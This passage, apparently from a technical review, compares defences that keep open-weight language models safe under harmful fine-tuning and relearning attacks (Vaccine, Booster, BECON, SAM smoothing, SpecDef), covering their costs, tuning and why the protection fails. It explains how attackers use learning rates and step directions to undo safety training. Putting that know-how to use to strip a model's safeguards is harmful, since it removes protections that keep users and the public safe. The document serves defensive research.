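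Training with Vaccine took almost exactly twice as long in all three tests, as expected, because it computes two gradients per step instead of one. Huang and colleagues' original tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU, measured 0.73 seconds per step with Vaccine and 0.37 without it, and the ratio was about the same on two other models, OPT-2.7B and Vicuna-7B. Memory rose by only 0.12 GB, because Vaccine shifts hidden states, which take up little space with a batch of five.

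Booster's running time is harder to predict. It computes three gradients per step, but it took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training in its developers' test and 5.1 times as long in the *Antibody* test, which also used an A100. Ordinary training took one hour in the *Antibody* test, so each of Booster's two extra gradients added about two hours. They may have taken longer because the harmful answers were longer than the refusals or because the code was less efficient.

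Longer answers could also explain much of the 8.5 GB that Booster added in Huang and colleagues' test. They attribute the increase to three stored gradients and a batch of harmful data. With LoRA at rank 32, however, three gradients would take at most about 1.3 GB, even at four bytes per number. The rest probably comes from activations, which take more memory when answers are longer.

Absolute figures vary too much between papers to compare directly. RepNoise needed 45 GB of memory in *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), 72 GB in the *Booster* test and 87 GB in the BECON test, although all three tests trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA and a batch size of 10. Dividing by a baseline from the same test removes some of this variation, but not all of it, as Booster's two results show.

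### How BECON trades time for memory

Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to compare BECON's overhead with that of TAR, RepNoise and an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues, which trains on the condition number more directly than BECON does. Reserved memory includes space that the training software holds but isn't using.

| Method | Peak memory in use (GB) | Peak reserved memory (GB) | Time (hours) |
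|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 51.7 | 60.0 | 5.7 |
| TAR | 61.1 | 78.1 | 2.7 |
| RepNoise | 65.9 | 87.1 | 2.6 |
| Direct condition-number training | – | 79.5 | 1.5 |

BECON took about twice as long as TAR and RepNoise but reserved 18 GB less memory than TAR and 27 GB less than RepNoise. Its memory in use was 9 GB lower than TAR's and 14 GB lower than RepNoise's.

TAR and RepNoise keep hidden states in memory to compute their losses. BECON instead keeps one copy of the model and computes its gradients one at a time. It shifts the weights, computes a gradient, then uses a stored gradient to undo the shift before the next calculation. This lets the GPU reuse the same memory, but the calculations cannot run in parallel.

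Part of BECON's extra time goes into making the curvature uneven. The exact condition number is too expensive to compute, so BECON uses gradient lengths as a substitute. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It splits the batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups of four and computes a gradient for each group.
2. It selects the longest and the shortest of the four gradients.
3. For each of these two, it moves the weights a short distance against the gradient g and computes the same group's gradient again, which gives a finite-difference estimate of Hg.
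4. It uses 2Hg, the gradient of ‖g‖², to make the longest gradient longer and the shortest one shorter.

The substitution works because the group gradients can also be used to estimate the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. With four groups of four, the estimate's largest curvature is at least the squared length of the longest group gradient, and its smallest nonzero curvature is at most the squared length of the shortest. If those squared lengths were 9 and 1, the estimate's condition number would be at least 9.

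The four group gradients together take about as much computation as one gradient on the whole batch, and the two repeated gradients take a quarter of that each. BECON therefore adds about 1.5 gradient evaluations to the three it shares with Booster. Running time may rise by more than this, because a GPU processes small groups less efficiently than one large batch.

Strictly, the Gauss-Newton estimate requires sampling each answer from the model's own predictions. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the harmful answers already in the dataset, which avoids sampling every token. When they tested the stricter version, harmful scores differed by at most 1.7 percentage points and task accuracy by at most 1.1, so the shortcut seems safe to use. Measuring the true condition number was so computationally demanding that they did it only for one LoRA module in a model with 0.6 billion weights.

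Direct condition-number training took about a quarter as long as BECON but gave no protection. After fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful, the model's harmful score was 27.8 on the mathematics task and about 38 on the other two. Ordinary safety training gave lower scores on all three, from 23.9 to 36.3. Zheng and colleagues developed condition-number training for linear models and image classifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to language models, so a better adaptation might work better.

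In the comparison with TAR and RepNoise, BECON ran with a batch size of 16 and the other two with 10, so its memory advantage would probably be larger if the batch sizes were equal. The GPUs may also have differed, since Nguyen and colleagues used A100s, H100s and H200s, and RepNoise's 87 GB would not fit on an 80 GB card. If RepNoise ran on a faster GPU than BECON, some of the difference in time came from the hardware.

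The BECON paper gives no time for ordinary safety training either. The nearest substitute is the one-hour run of such training in *Antibody*, which used the same model, batch size, LoRA rank and number of epochs. Compared with that run, BECON takes about 5.7 times as long, almost the same ratio as *Antibody*, but different GPUs could make this estimate wrong.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging adds much less computation because it needs no extra gradients. SK Telecom describes the overhead of merging the last six checkpoints of its 688-billion-weight model as negligible, but doesn't give a time. Training took about 70 days on 512 GPUs. The merged checkpoints span only the last 8 billion of about 8.2 trillion training tokens, so the developer needs to keep extra copies only at the end of training. At two bytes per weight, the six copies take up about 8.3 TB of disk.

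The program merged the weights one shard at a time, so no single processor had to hold six complete models. A developer averaging checkpoints from an unlearning run could do the same.

According to the same report, SK Telecom, a large developer, accepted a training slowdown of about 5% to add Gated Norm, a component that limits unusually large values inside the network. Using SAM throughout pre-training would double the number of gradients to compute, so the same GPUs would need roughly another 70 days. Applying SAM only during unlearning or safety training avoids most of this extra time.

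### Costs paid once and costs paid for every customer

A defence built into the released model adds no time to later fine-tuning. In the *Booster* test, the defence added 1.32 hours to safety training, and each customer's fine-tuning took 0.10 hours with or without it. Spread over 1,000 customers, the extra training comes to about five seconds each. However, the developer has to repeat it for each new model and after changing the safety training.

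Defences that act during fine-tuning add overhead to every fine-tuning run. Lisa did not increase the time taken in the *Booster* or *Antibody* tests, but it raised peak memory during fine-tuning by 5 GB in the *Booster* test and 14 GB in the *Antibody* test.

*Antibody* adds 4.81 hours to safety training, which is done once, and increases each customer's fine-tuning from 0.26 to 0.46 hours because it has to calculate the example weights. After about 24 customers, the extra fine-tuning time exceeds the extra safety training time, and for 1,000 customers it would total 200 hours, although the paper calls the increase per customer minimal.

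The exact size of *Antibody*'s measured increase is uncertain. Fine-tuning a Vaccine model took only 0.16 hours in the same test, although Vaccine uses standard fine-tuning. Differences in the set-up can therefore change the time by 0.10 hours, half that increase.

For a provider with many customers, using Booster followed by Lisa could take less time than using *Antibody*, and the two approaches gave similar protection in earlier tests. If the time and memory figures measured for each method separately also hold when Booster and Lisa are combined, fine-tuning would stay at 0.26 hours per customer. Peak memory during fine-tuning would be 54 GB instead of 43 GB, so the better choice depends on whether the provider is short of time or memory.

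Combining Booster with Vaccine is less attractive because it needs a fourth gradient per step, and so about a third more computation than Booster alone. With 500 safety-training examples, the combination reduced the average harmful score only slightly, from 45.1 to 41.2, and the model remained very vulnerable.

### The cost of finding good settings

A badly chosen setting can make a defence useless. Booster's settings include a penalty strength λ and the length α of its simulated attack step. Huang and colleagues varied these one at a time, then fine-tuned each model on data that was 10% harmful.

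| Setting | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No simulated step (α = 0) | 31.8 |
| α = 0.01 | 4.7 |
| α = 0.1 (default) | 8.3 |
| α = 0.5 | 72.4 |
| α = 1 | 78.0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 25.6 |
| λ = 20 | 5.2 |
| λ = 50 | 23.4 |
| λ = 100 | 77.2 |

A step five times the default length left the model far less safe than it was with no defence. The safe range for λ is wider, but a value that is too high still ruins the protection.

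They tried seven positive values of λ and five of α, which makes 11 Booster runs if the default is counted once. At 1.86 hours each, these would take about 20 hours, as long as 38 runs of ordinary safety training. Trying every combination of the values would take 35 runs and 65 hours. Either search would take much longer than the 1.32 hours that Booster adds to a single run.

Attacking every candidate adds 0.10 hours per model, plus the time to generate and score the answers. Testing several attack lengths and learning rates multiplies this time.

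BECON has more settings to choose, and those that work for one task may not suit another. Nguyen and colleagues used a perturbation radius of 0.1 for safety training and 0.01 for unlearning, and weighted the curvature terms at 0.1 and 0.005 respectively. The temperature and the weight on the plateau term also differed between the two tasks.

If a developer follows their practice of using the same value for both step lengths and the same weight for both curvature terms, four main settings remain. Trying three values of each in every combination would take 81 runs, or about 460 hours at 5.7 hours per run. Starting from a default and changing one setting at a time would take nine runs, or about 51 hours, but could miss a good combination.

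Random variation increases the number of runs the search needs. When *Targeted Vaccine* varied the perturbation size from 1 to 6, the harmful scores were 14.8, 16.2, 15.0, 19.8, 10.6 and 16.6. The scores show no steady trend, so the 10.6 at size 5 could be luck. Testing each value with three seeds would take 18 runs instead of six.

A method needs less tuning if it is less sensitive to its settings. In *Antibody*, every positive weight tested for the refusal term gave a harmful score between 1.2 and 2.2, compared with 4.4 without the term. A developer could reasonably choose a weight from the tested range and use the computation to tune a more sensitive setting.

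*Antibody* also adjusts its penalty strength automatically. With the paper's choice of a_t, the formula becomes

λ_t = max{0, ξ − sᵀb / ‖s‖²}

where s and b are again the gradients of the sharpness and the safety-training loss. The calculation needs little more than two sums over the weights, which is negligible beside a gradient. Using this rule in Booster reduced the harmful score on news articles from 15.9 to 9.0. However, the developer still has to choose ξ. When the two gradients are at right angles, the strength is simply ξ, so the rule replaces one setting with another.

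Booster can also work with far less harmful data. With 50 harmful examples, the harmful score after an attack was 5.1, close to the 4.0 with 5,000, but with 20 examples it was 54.0. Using fewer harmful examples saves the work of collecting dangerous answers, but each training step takes just as long. The developer should not cut the safety examples in the same way, since Booster did badly in the *Antibody* test when both sets were reduced to 1,000.

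### Training and perturbing fewer layers

T-Vaccine, the method introduced in *Targeted Vaccine*, needs less memory than ordinary safety training. On Llama-2-7B, its memory use peaked at 23.5 GB, compared with 33.8 GB for ordinary training and 34.3 GB for Vaccine. It stayed below 24 GB on all four models tested, so it can fit on a high-end consumer GPU. The experiments used a 48 GB A6000, LoRA at rank 8 and a batch size of 10.

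Every 200 steps, the program measures how strongly the loss on harmful answers responds to changes in each layer's output, using the length of the gradient. It then sets each layer's chance of selection in proportion to that length. At each step, the program draws eight layers, shifts their outputs as Vaccine does and trains only those layers.

T-Vaccine saves memory mainly by freezing the other layers, so the program does not have to store their activations, gradients or optimiser averages. Ordinary safety training with frozen layers should save memory too. T-Vaccine still computes two gradients per step, so using less memory does not necessarily make the run shorter.

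T-Vaccine also protected better than Vaccine. With a tenth of the data harmful, it scored 15.0 on the film-review task, compared with 23.8 for Vaccine (lower is better). In a separate test of Vaccine, perturbing only about the first 20 layers gave a score of 14.6, much better than perturbing all 32. The last layers also had the smallest gradients on harmful data, so T-Vaccine tends to leave them out.

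Adding layers beyond eight brought little benefit.

| Layers trained at each step | Harmful score | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 27.0 |
| 17 | 14.2 | 30.0 |

The differences between results with eight or more layers are smaller than the variation between perturbation sizes, so they may be noise. The same approach might reduce the memory that SAM needs for unlearning, but the best layers could be different. With RMU, Fan and colleagues got better resistance by extending the shift to more early layers.

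PRISM saves computation by doing some of its adversarial training outside the language model. Yan and colleagues train the probe on hidden states from the original model, whose weights stay fixed, so they can compute these states once and save them. Finding a damaging shift then takes only the gradient of the small probe. The later unlearning stage still uses SAM on the full model.

### Cheaper forms of SAM

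SAM's extra gradient is one of three in each unlearning step, so removing it would save a third of the computation. ESAM, LookSAM, momentum-based SAM and SAMPa reduce the computation or the running time in different ways. Researchers developed them mainly to train more accurate models with less computation. A developer using one as a defence should repeat the relearning attack, because a rougher estimate of the worst point might weaken the protection.

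ESAM reduces the work in both of SAM's gradient calculations. It perturbs only a random subset of the weights, so the first backward pass can skip the weight gradients for the rest. It then runs a forward pass on the whole batch with the perturbed weights, and uses only the examples whose loss rose most for the second backward pass.

If ESAM keeps half the examples, the second gradient takes about two-thirds of its usual computation: one third for the full forward pass and one third for half of the backward pass. An unlearning step would then take about 2.67 gradient evaluations instead of three, before counting any saving from perturbing fewer weights. Selecting examples cannot help when each step uses only one.

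LookSAM computes the full SAM gradient only once every few steps. It splits that gradient into a part along the ordinary gradient and a part perpendicular to it, then reuses the perpendicular part. For example, with the loss ½(100x² + y²), the ordinary gradient at (0.01, 1) is (1, 1), and SAM's gradient is (8.07, 1.07). The part along (1, 1) is (4.57, 4.57), which leaves a perpendicular part of (3.50, −3.50). For the next few steps, LookSAM computes only the ordinary gradient and adds a rescaled copy of (3.50, −3.50).

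This relies on the stored part changing slowly. If the developer refreshes it every five steps, a 125-step unlearning run takes 275 gradient evaluations, compared with 375 for SAM and 250 for plain unlearning. The stored part needs another 14 GB for a model with seven billion weights, unless the developer uses LoRA. The developer also has to tune the refresh interval and the rescaling strength.

Momentum-based SAM avoids the first gradient computation by shifting the weights along a running average of past gradients, then computes one gradient at the shifted point. In ordinary training, the optimiser often stores such an average already. In unlearning, that average mixes gradients from the forget and retain sets, so it may point away from the worst shift for the forget loss. A separate average for the forget set would fix this and need no more gradient evaluations than plain unlearning, but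 it would use another 14 GB of memory.

SAMPa shortens each SAM training step by computing two gradients at once. SAM normally needs its first gradient to determine the shift before it can start the second. SAMPa predicts the weights after the next step and computes a gradient there on one GPU, while another GPU computes the current SAM gradient. The gradient at the predicted weights then determines the next shift. With fast communication between the two GPUs, this can almost halve the time per step in ordinary training, but total GPU time stays about the same.

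Some of the work in unlearning can already run in parallel. One GPU can compute the retain gradient while another computes the first forget gradient, after which SAM needs only one more round. SAMPa could compute all three gradients in one round, but it would need a third GPU.

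## Is flatness the cause of the resistance, and why does it give way?

Flatness probably causes some of the resistance, but no experiment has separated it from the other effects of smoothing. The protection gives way because an attack can follow steep directions that a general test of flatness misses. An attack also soon moves the weights much further than the distance over which training checked the loss. A loss that is steep in some directions and almost level in others can slow an attacker too, so flatness is not the only geometry that helps.

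### The loss surfaces and the layer test

Fan and colleagues support the flatness explanation with plots of the prediction loss at

θ + x r₁ + y r₂

where θ is the unlearned model, r₁ and r₂ are random directions with Gaussian entries, and x and y set how far to move along each. The loss is high where the model predicts the forget text badly, so a well-unlearned model sits on high ground and the attacker wants to get down. Smoothing flattens this ground for the forget set but hardly changes it for the retain set.

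However, the smoothness of a plot is a poor guide to how well the model resists relearning. The surfaces for all five smoothing techniques look smooth, but unlearning effectiveness (UE) after three epochs of relearning ranged from 0.42 with randomised smoothing to 0.59 with SAM, compared with 0.37 for plain NPO. Randomised smoothing is the most revealing case because it trains on random shifts, which the plots also use. Its UE was slightly higher than that of curvature regularisation after one epoch (0.65 against 0.62) but clearly lower after three (0.42 against 0.52).

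The layer test is better evidence, because the unlearning method and the trained layers stayed the same while the flatness varied. Plain RMU's loss surface had a sharp change at the centre. Applying SAM's shift to layers 5 to 7, which RMU trains, made the surface slightly smoother, and extending the shift to layers 1 to 7 made it smoother still. Resistance to three epochs of relearning improved in the same order.

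The improvement was small, though. UE after the attack was 0.36 for plain RMU and 0.41 with the seven-layer shift, so SAM preserved about a fifth of the unlearning instead of a twentieth. Going from three layers to seven can explain only part of that gap. With gradient difference, which trains the whole model, SAM raised UE after the same attack from 0.36 to 0.53.

Smoothing may also make the unlearning itself more thorough. In their jailbreak tests, Fan and colleagues compared each unlearned model's token probabilities with those of the original model. Probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer stayed close to the original with plain NPO but moved much further away with smoothing. That alone might make the model harder to attack, regardless of how flat the loss is around it. A fair test of flatness would compare models that have forgotten equally well but differ in flatness, and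 nobody has published one for these techniques.

### Random directions and chosen ones

A random direction can reveal very little about a model with billions of weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied how fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety. They describe the curvature of the safety loss with the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers. If the loss near the released model is quadratic, a random move of length η raises it on average by

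η² Tr(F) / (2n)

where Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions and n is the number of weights.

Suppose a model with seven billion weights has a curvature of 10 in 100 directions and zero in the others. A move of length 1 in a random direction would raise the loss by about 0.00000007, while a move of the same length along one of the 100 steep directions would raise it by 5. The loss would therefore look flat on a plot along two random directions.

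Fan and colleagues' plots do show sharpness around plain NPO, perhaps because the plots cover long distances. A direction with a standard normal entry for each of seven billion weights has a length of about 84,000. Unless Fan and colleagues rescaled the directions, x = 0.001 is a move of length 84, which is 8,400 times SAM's radius of 0.01. The plots would then show the average steepness over a wide area, but not the steepness in the few directions that an attacker would choose.

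Safety seems to depend on a small part of the model. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed the model's safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, random noise destroyed refusals before usefulness, which also suggests that the safe region is narrow. A model can therefore stay safe when its weights move far in most directions, yet lose its safety after a small move in a few others.

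Harmful fine-tuning results show the same gap between random and chosen directions. Nguyen and colleagues scored two defended models with VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over sampled weight changes. BECON scored 31.8 and Booster 18.8, where higher is safer. But when an attacker fine-tuned the published weights on harmful data, neither defence was consistently better.

SAM has an advantage over a random plot because it searches along the gradient of the forget loss, which is close to the direction a relearning attacker follows. Its benefit also extended beyond that direction. When Fan and colleagues attacked with 60 examples of news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews, the SAM model kept a higher UE than plain NPO in each case.

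A model that starts in a flat region of the safety loss can move into a sharper one during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the sharpness of this loss, as measured by the Fisher matrix, yet the models stopped refusing harmful requests after a few steps of training on ordinary instructions. During those steps, sharpness built up again in the late MLP modules, the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents what is harmful, but its late layers no longer turn this into a refusal.

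They also compared random training examples with examples whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety. All three sets did similar damage, so the attacker's choice of text was not the main factor. These results are compatible with those of Springer and colleagues, because a loss that is flatter overall may still be steep in a few directions.

### How far an attack moves the weights

An attack can leave SAM's search region on its first step. An early Adam step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate, so at a rate of 10⁻⁵ its length for seven billion weights is

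10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.84

or 84 times SAM's radius. Nguyen and colleagues used this learning rate for relearning, and a pass through 60 examples took 15 steps.

| Movement | Length | Multiple of SAM's radius |
|---|---|---|
| SAM's shift | 0.01 | 1 |
| One early Adam step | 0.84 | 84 |
| 15 such steps in unrelated directions | 3.2 | 324 |
| 15 such steps in the same direction | 12.5 | 1,255 |

Real attacks fall between the last two rows if every step has its full length, but learning-rate warm-up would shorten the first steps. Much of the movement also doesn't follow the gradient. If the gradient were spread equally over 1% of the weights and were zero elsewhere, only a tenth of the length of Adam's first step would lie along it. That component would still be 0.084 long, about eight times the radius.

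SAM can nevertheless protect a model well beyond its radius, because the radius is only the distance at which SAM measures the slope. If the curvature stays about the same further out, a measurement at 0.01 is a good guide to the loss at 0.84. Moving 0.84 from a minimum raises the loss by 35 where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.35 where it is 1. The protection ends where the curvature changes, and SAM's training doesn't measure how far away that is.

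In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how long unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could resist relearning at different learning rates. They counted the steps each model took to answer 60% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, up to a limit of 510 steps. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, neither NPO model reached 60%. Plain NPO ended at 51% and NPO with SAM at 46%.

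At five times that rate, plain NPO took 66 steps on average and NPO with SAM took 73. The standard deviation was 11 steps for each, so SAM's advantage could easily be chance. The two methods also performed nearly the same at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. At the lowest rate, gradient difference without smoothing did slightly better than NPO with SAM, ending at 44%. These results support SAM much less strongly than Fan and colleagues' own results do, although the model and attack were different.

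A flat loss can even help an attacker who is free to choose the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. The limit is 0.02 for a curvature of 100 and 2 for a curvature of 1, so reducing the curvature a hundredfold lets the attacker use a learning rate 100 times higher. Rosati and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt defences that only reduce curvature.

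### How a small gradient can grow

Curvature can make a gradient grow again after the developer has made it small. Suppose an attacker runs gradient ascent on a forget loss that depends on one weight, with a starting slope of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the curvature is 1, each step multiplies the slope by 1.1, so it reaches 1.17 after 50 steps. If the curvature is 0.1, each step multiplies the slope by only 1.01, so it is still about 0.016 after 50 steps. The two models would look equally well defended at the start because their starting slopes are the same.

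Springer and colleagues describe a related effect in which curvature bends the path of training towards directions that affect safety. For example, suppose a customer's task has the loss x + 0.1xy, while safety depends only on y and has the loss 50y². The task's gradient at the starting point (0, 0) is (1, 0), so the first step changes only x and doesn't affect safety. But that step makes x negative, which gives the task loss a slope along y, so the next step changes y too.

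If t is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate, then early in training x ≈ −t and y ≈ 0.05t², so the safety loss is about 0.125t⁴. The loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that the drift towards sensitive directions grows at least as fast as t², and the safety loss at least as fast as t⁴. Checking only the first gradient would not detect this damage.

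The proof covers only early training and assumes that the released model is already optimal for the safety behaviour and that the fine-tuning gradient starts at right angles to the sensitive directions. The second assumption suits a harmless task but not a relearning attack, whose gradient points towards the removed knowledge from the start, so the t⁴ law can't be used to forecast relearning. Even so, a low gradient at the released weights protects the model from relearning only if the curvature does not soon increase that gradient.

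Rosati and colleagues found that the gradient in the defended models they studied was often larger at first than in the base model. A large initial gradient makes sense for an unlearned model, because it predicts the forget text very badly. In runs where RepNoise, NPO or gradient difference resisted the attack, the gradient later became small and the loss stopped changing. The flat region that mattered was therefore somewhere along the attacker's path, not at the released weights.

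### Other explanations

Smoothed models might resist fine-tuning attacks because unlearning moved them further from the original, so the attacker has further to go. In one worst-case bound that Rosati and colleagues use, doubling the distance to the attacker's destination quadruples the number of steps. But they point out that fine-tuning usually ends close to where it starts, and that methods designed to push the weights far away have not worked.

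Weight averaging also provides evidence that distance from the original model does not fully explain the resistance. Averaging checkpoints from the unlearning run should move the weights slightly back towards the original, yet the averaged model resisted a light attack almost as well as the SAM model. Some of SAM's benefit could still come from distance, because its steps might point more consistently away from the original model. Fan and colleagues do not report how far each model moved, but anyone could measure this for the models they published.

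The defences might instead work by making the attacker's gradients noisy, so that the gradient from each batch points in a misleading direction. Rosati and colleagues tested this by averaging the gradient over more examples, which should reduce the noise. This made little difference for most of the defences, so noise is probably not the main cause of the resistance.

They favour the explanation that the loss is flat only for particular data. The weight matrices of the defended models stretched their inputs by almost the same factors as those of the base model, so the defences had not flattened the network as a whole. Harmful text may produce internal signals in directions that the matrices barely amplify. The loss on that text would then change little when the weights change, while the loss on other text would respond normally. This would fit Fan and colleagues' plots, which differ on the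 forget set but not on the retain set.

To test whether flatness causes the resistance, Rosati and colleagues raised the curvature of the defended models without changing their answers. NPO with SAM then reached the 60% target after about 70 steps, whereas before the change it had not reached it in 510. However, the same change cut the undefended model's time from 100 steps to 20, so it speeds up training generally. The experiment shows that the resistance is fragile, but it only weakly supports flatness as the cause.

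Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, explain the resistance by the data instead. They analyse an unlearning run that starts at a minimum, lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. If the loss curves in the same directions on both sets, the two updates largely cancel and the weights stay at the minimum. If the loss on the forget set curves in other directions, any small deviation along them grows at every step and the weights leave the minimum.

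They also prove, for a simple image classifier, that examples are easier to unlearn when the model had to memorise them individually. Examples that share a strong pattern are harder to unlearn because changing one affects the others. This might help explain why Tang and Khanna's classifiers regained more of the forget set when the original training used ASAM, which favours shared patterns over memorised detail.

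This analysis cannot replace flatness as an explanation for resistance to relearning, because it predicts whether unlearning can leave the original minimum rather than whether an attacker can return to it. It also assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the start, which is far from true of an unlearned model on its forget set.

### The opposite strategy

Some defences try to make the harmful loss much steeper in some directions than in others, instead of flat. The valley ½(100x² + y²) shows how this can slow an attacker trying to reach the minimum. Its steep walls, with a curvature of 100, limit the learning rate to less than 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the gentle direction, y, so halving that distance takes 69 steps. If the walls had a curvature of 10,000, the attacker would need a rate of about 0.0001, and halving the distance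 would take 6,931 steps. Without the steep walls, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in a single step.

The condition number, κ, is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Zheng and colleagues justified raising it with a standard result for plain gradient descent:

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

where θ* is the attacker's destination and θ_t is the model after t steps. When κ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly.

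Nguyen and colleagues object that this is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so the attacker may arrive much sooner. In the valley, an attacker who starts at (1, 0) has to move only in the steep direction. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum, even though the condition number κ is 100. A large κ slows an attack only if much of the remaining loss lies in the gentle directions.

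Adam can weaken the obstacle further, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In the valley, its first step would move x and y by the same amount. It corrects the unevenness less well when the steep and gentle directions each involve many weights.

### Why BECON combines two terms

BECON's design rests on Nguyen and colleagues' lower bound for the harmful loss that remains after an attack. Let G_T be the gap between the loss after T steps and the lowest possible harmful loss. For learning rates from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max, where σ_max is the largest curvature, the bound is

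G_T ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵀ G₀ − c Σ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁻ⁱ⁾ ‖g_i‖²

The sum runs over the attacker's steps from i = 0 to T − 1, g_i is the gradient at step i, and c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate. The printed theorem starts the sum at i = 1, but the proof also requires the gradient at the released weights, i = 0. Without that term, the bound would be false for an attacker who reaches the minimum in one step.

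The first term is larger when the condition number, κ, is larger. After 100 steps, it is about 74% of the original gap when κ is 1,000 and almost zero when κ is 10. The second term makes small gradients preferable, because large ones can make the whole bound negative, and a negative bound guarantees nothing. BECON therefore has terms for both the condition number and gradient size. The bound also weakens with more steps or a higher learning rate, as BECON's protection did in the tests on published weights.

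The theorem assumes that the harmful loss has positive curvature everywhere and in every direction, so it must be bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. It also assumes that κ is above 2 and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at each step. Language models' losses do not satisfy the first assumption, and the attacks in the experiments used AdamW on small batches. The theorem therefore motivates BECON's design but does not guarantee that it works.

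Under these assumptions, the two requirements also overlap. In a bowl, the gradient can be small far above the minimum only if the loss curves very little in some direction. For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the loss is 2 above its minimum, the smallest curvature can be at most 0.0025. If the largest curvature is 100, the condition number κ must then be at least 40,000. A plateau of this kind therefore implies a large condition number, but the converse does not hold.

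Nguyen and colleagues also tested each term separately on Llama-2-7B, with a fifth of the customer's data harmful. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Safety training | Film reviews | News articles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 |
| With the condition-number terms only | 12.49 | 13.59 | 20.13 |
| With the plateau term only | 13.07 | 15.93 | 10.40 |
| With both (BECON) | 11.16 | 13.59 | 3.72 |

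On mathematics, the combination did much better than either part alone, even using the score of 8.92 that another comparison in the same paper gives for the plateau term. On film reviews, each part alone achieved most of the reduction, and on news articles, adding the plateau term to the condition-number terms changed nothing. The results also varied between models. Adding the plateau term reduced the score from 14.21 to 4.24 with Gemma-2-9B on news articles, but raised it from 3.05 to 4.77 with Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Using both parts is usually safer, but the experiments do not show that both are always necessary.

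The test also separates the two ideas less cleanly than the labels suggest. One of the condition-number terms shortens the shortest group gradient, which makes it a kind of gradient penalty, and another lengthens the longest, which works against the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues measured the true curvature in only one LoRA module, where the largest value did rise and the smallest did fall during training.

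### A limit on defences that slow training

Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, changes a few weight matrices to make the curvature extremely uneven. The largest curvature becomes enormous, while the model's answers stay practically the same. Training then breaks down at any learning rate high enough to teach the model something. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, strong enough settings stopped relearning at every learning rate they tried, and accuracy on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point.

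Unlike BECON, SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, so it would not suit a developer who wants customers to adapt the model.

Rosati and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that only slow convergence, including SpecDef, though doing so increases the model's size linearly. They therefore recommend such defences for preventing accidental loss of safety, not for stopping determined attackers with ample resources.

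The proof does not clearly cover SAM and the other smoothing techniques. It concerns methods that can raise the largest curvature without limit by changing the weights, whereas smoothing is meant to lower curvature. In one passage, Rosati and colleagues extend the result to any method that maximises training time on unsafe objectives. But after examining existing defences, including NPO with SAM, they write that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class", and this narrower reading matches what they proved.

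BECON combines condition-number terms, which raise the largest curvature, with a plateau term, which reduces the gradient. The theorem might apply to the condition-number terms but has no definite implication for the plateau term.

The evidence that smoothing is weak is therefore experimental. Rosati and colleagues tested several earlier defences against relearning, including NPO with SAM, and with every one the model eventually reached the 60% target at some ordinary learning rate. A smoothing method could in principle do better if it kept the loss flat along an attacker's whole path, but the developer would have to find that path before the attacker does.
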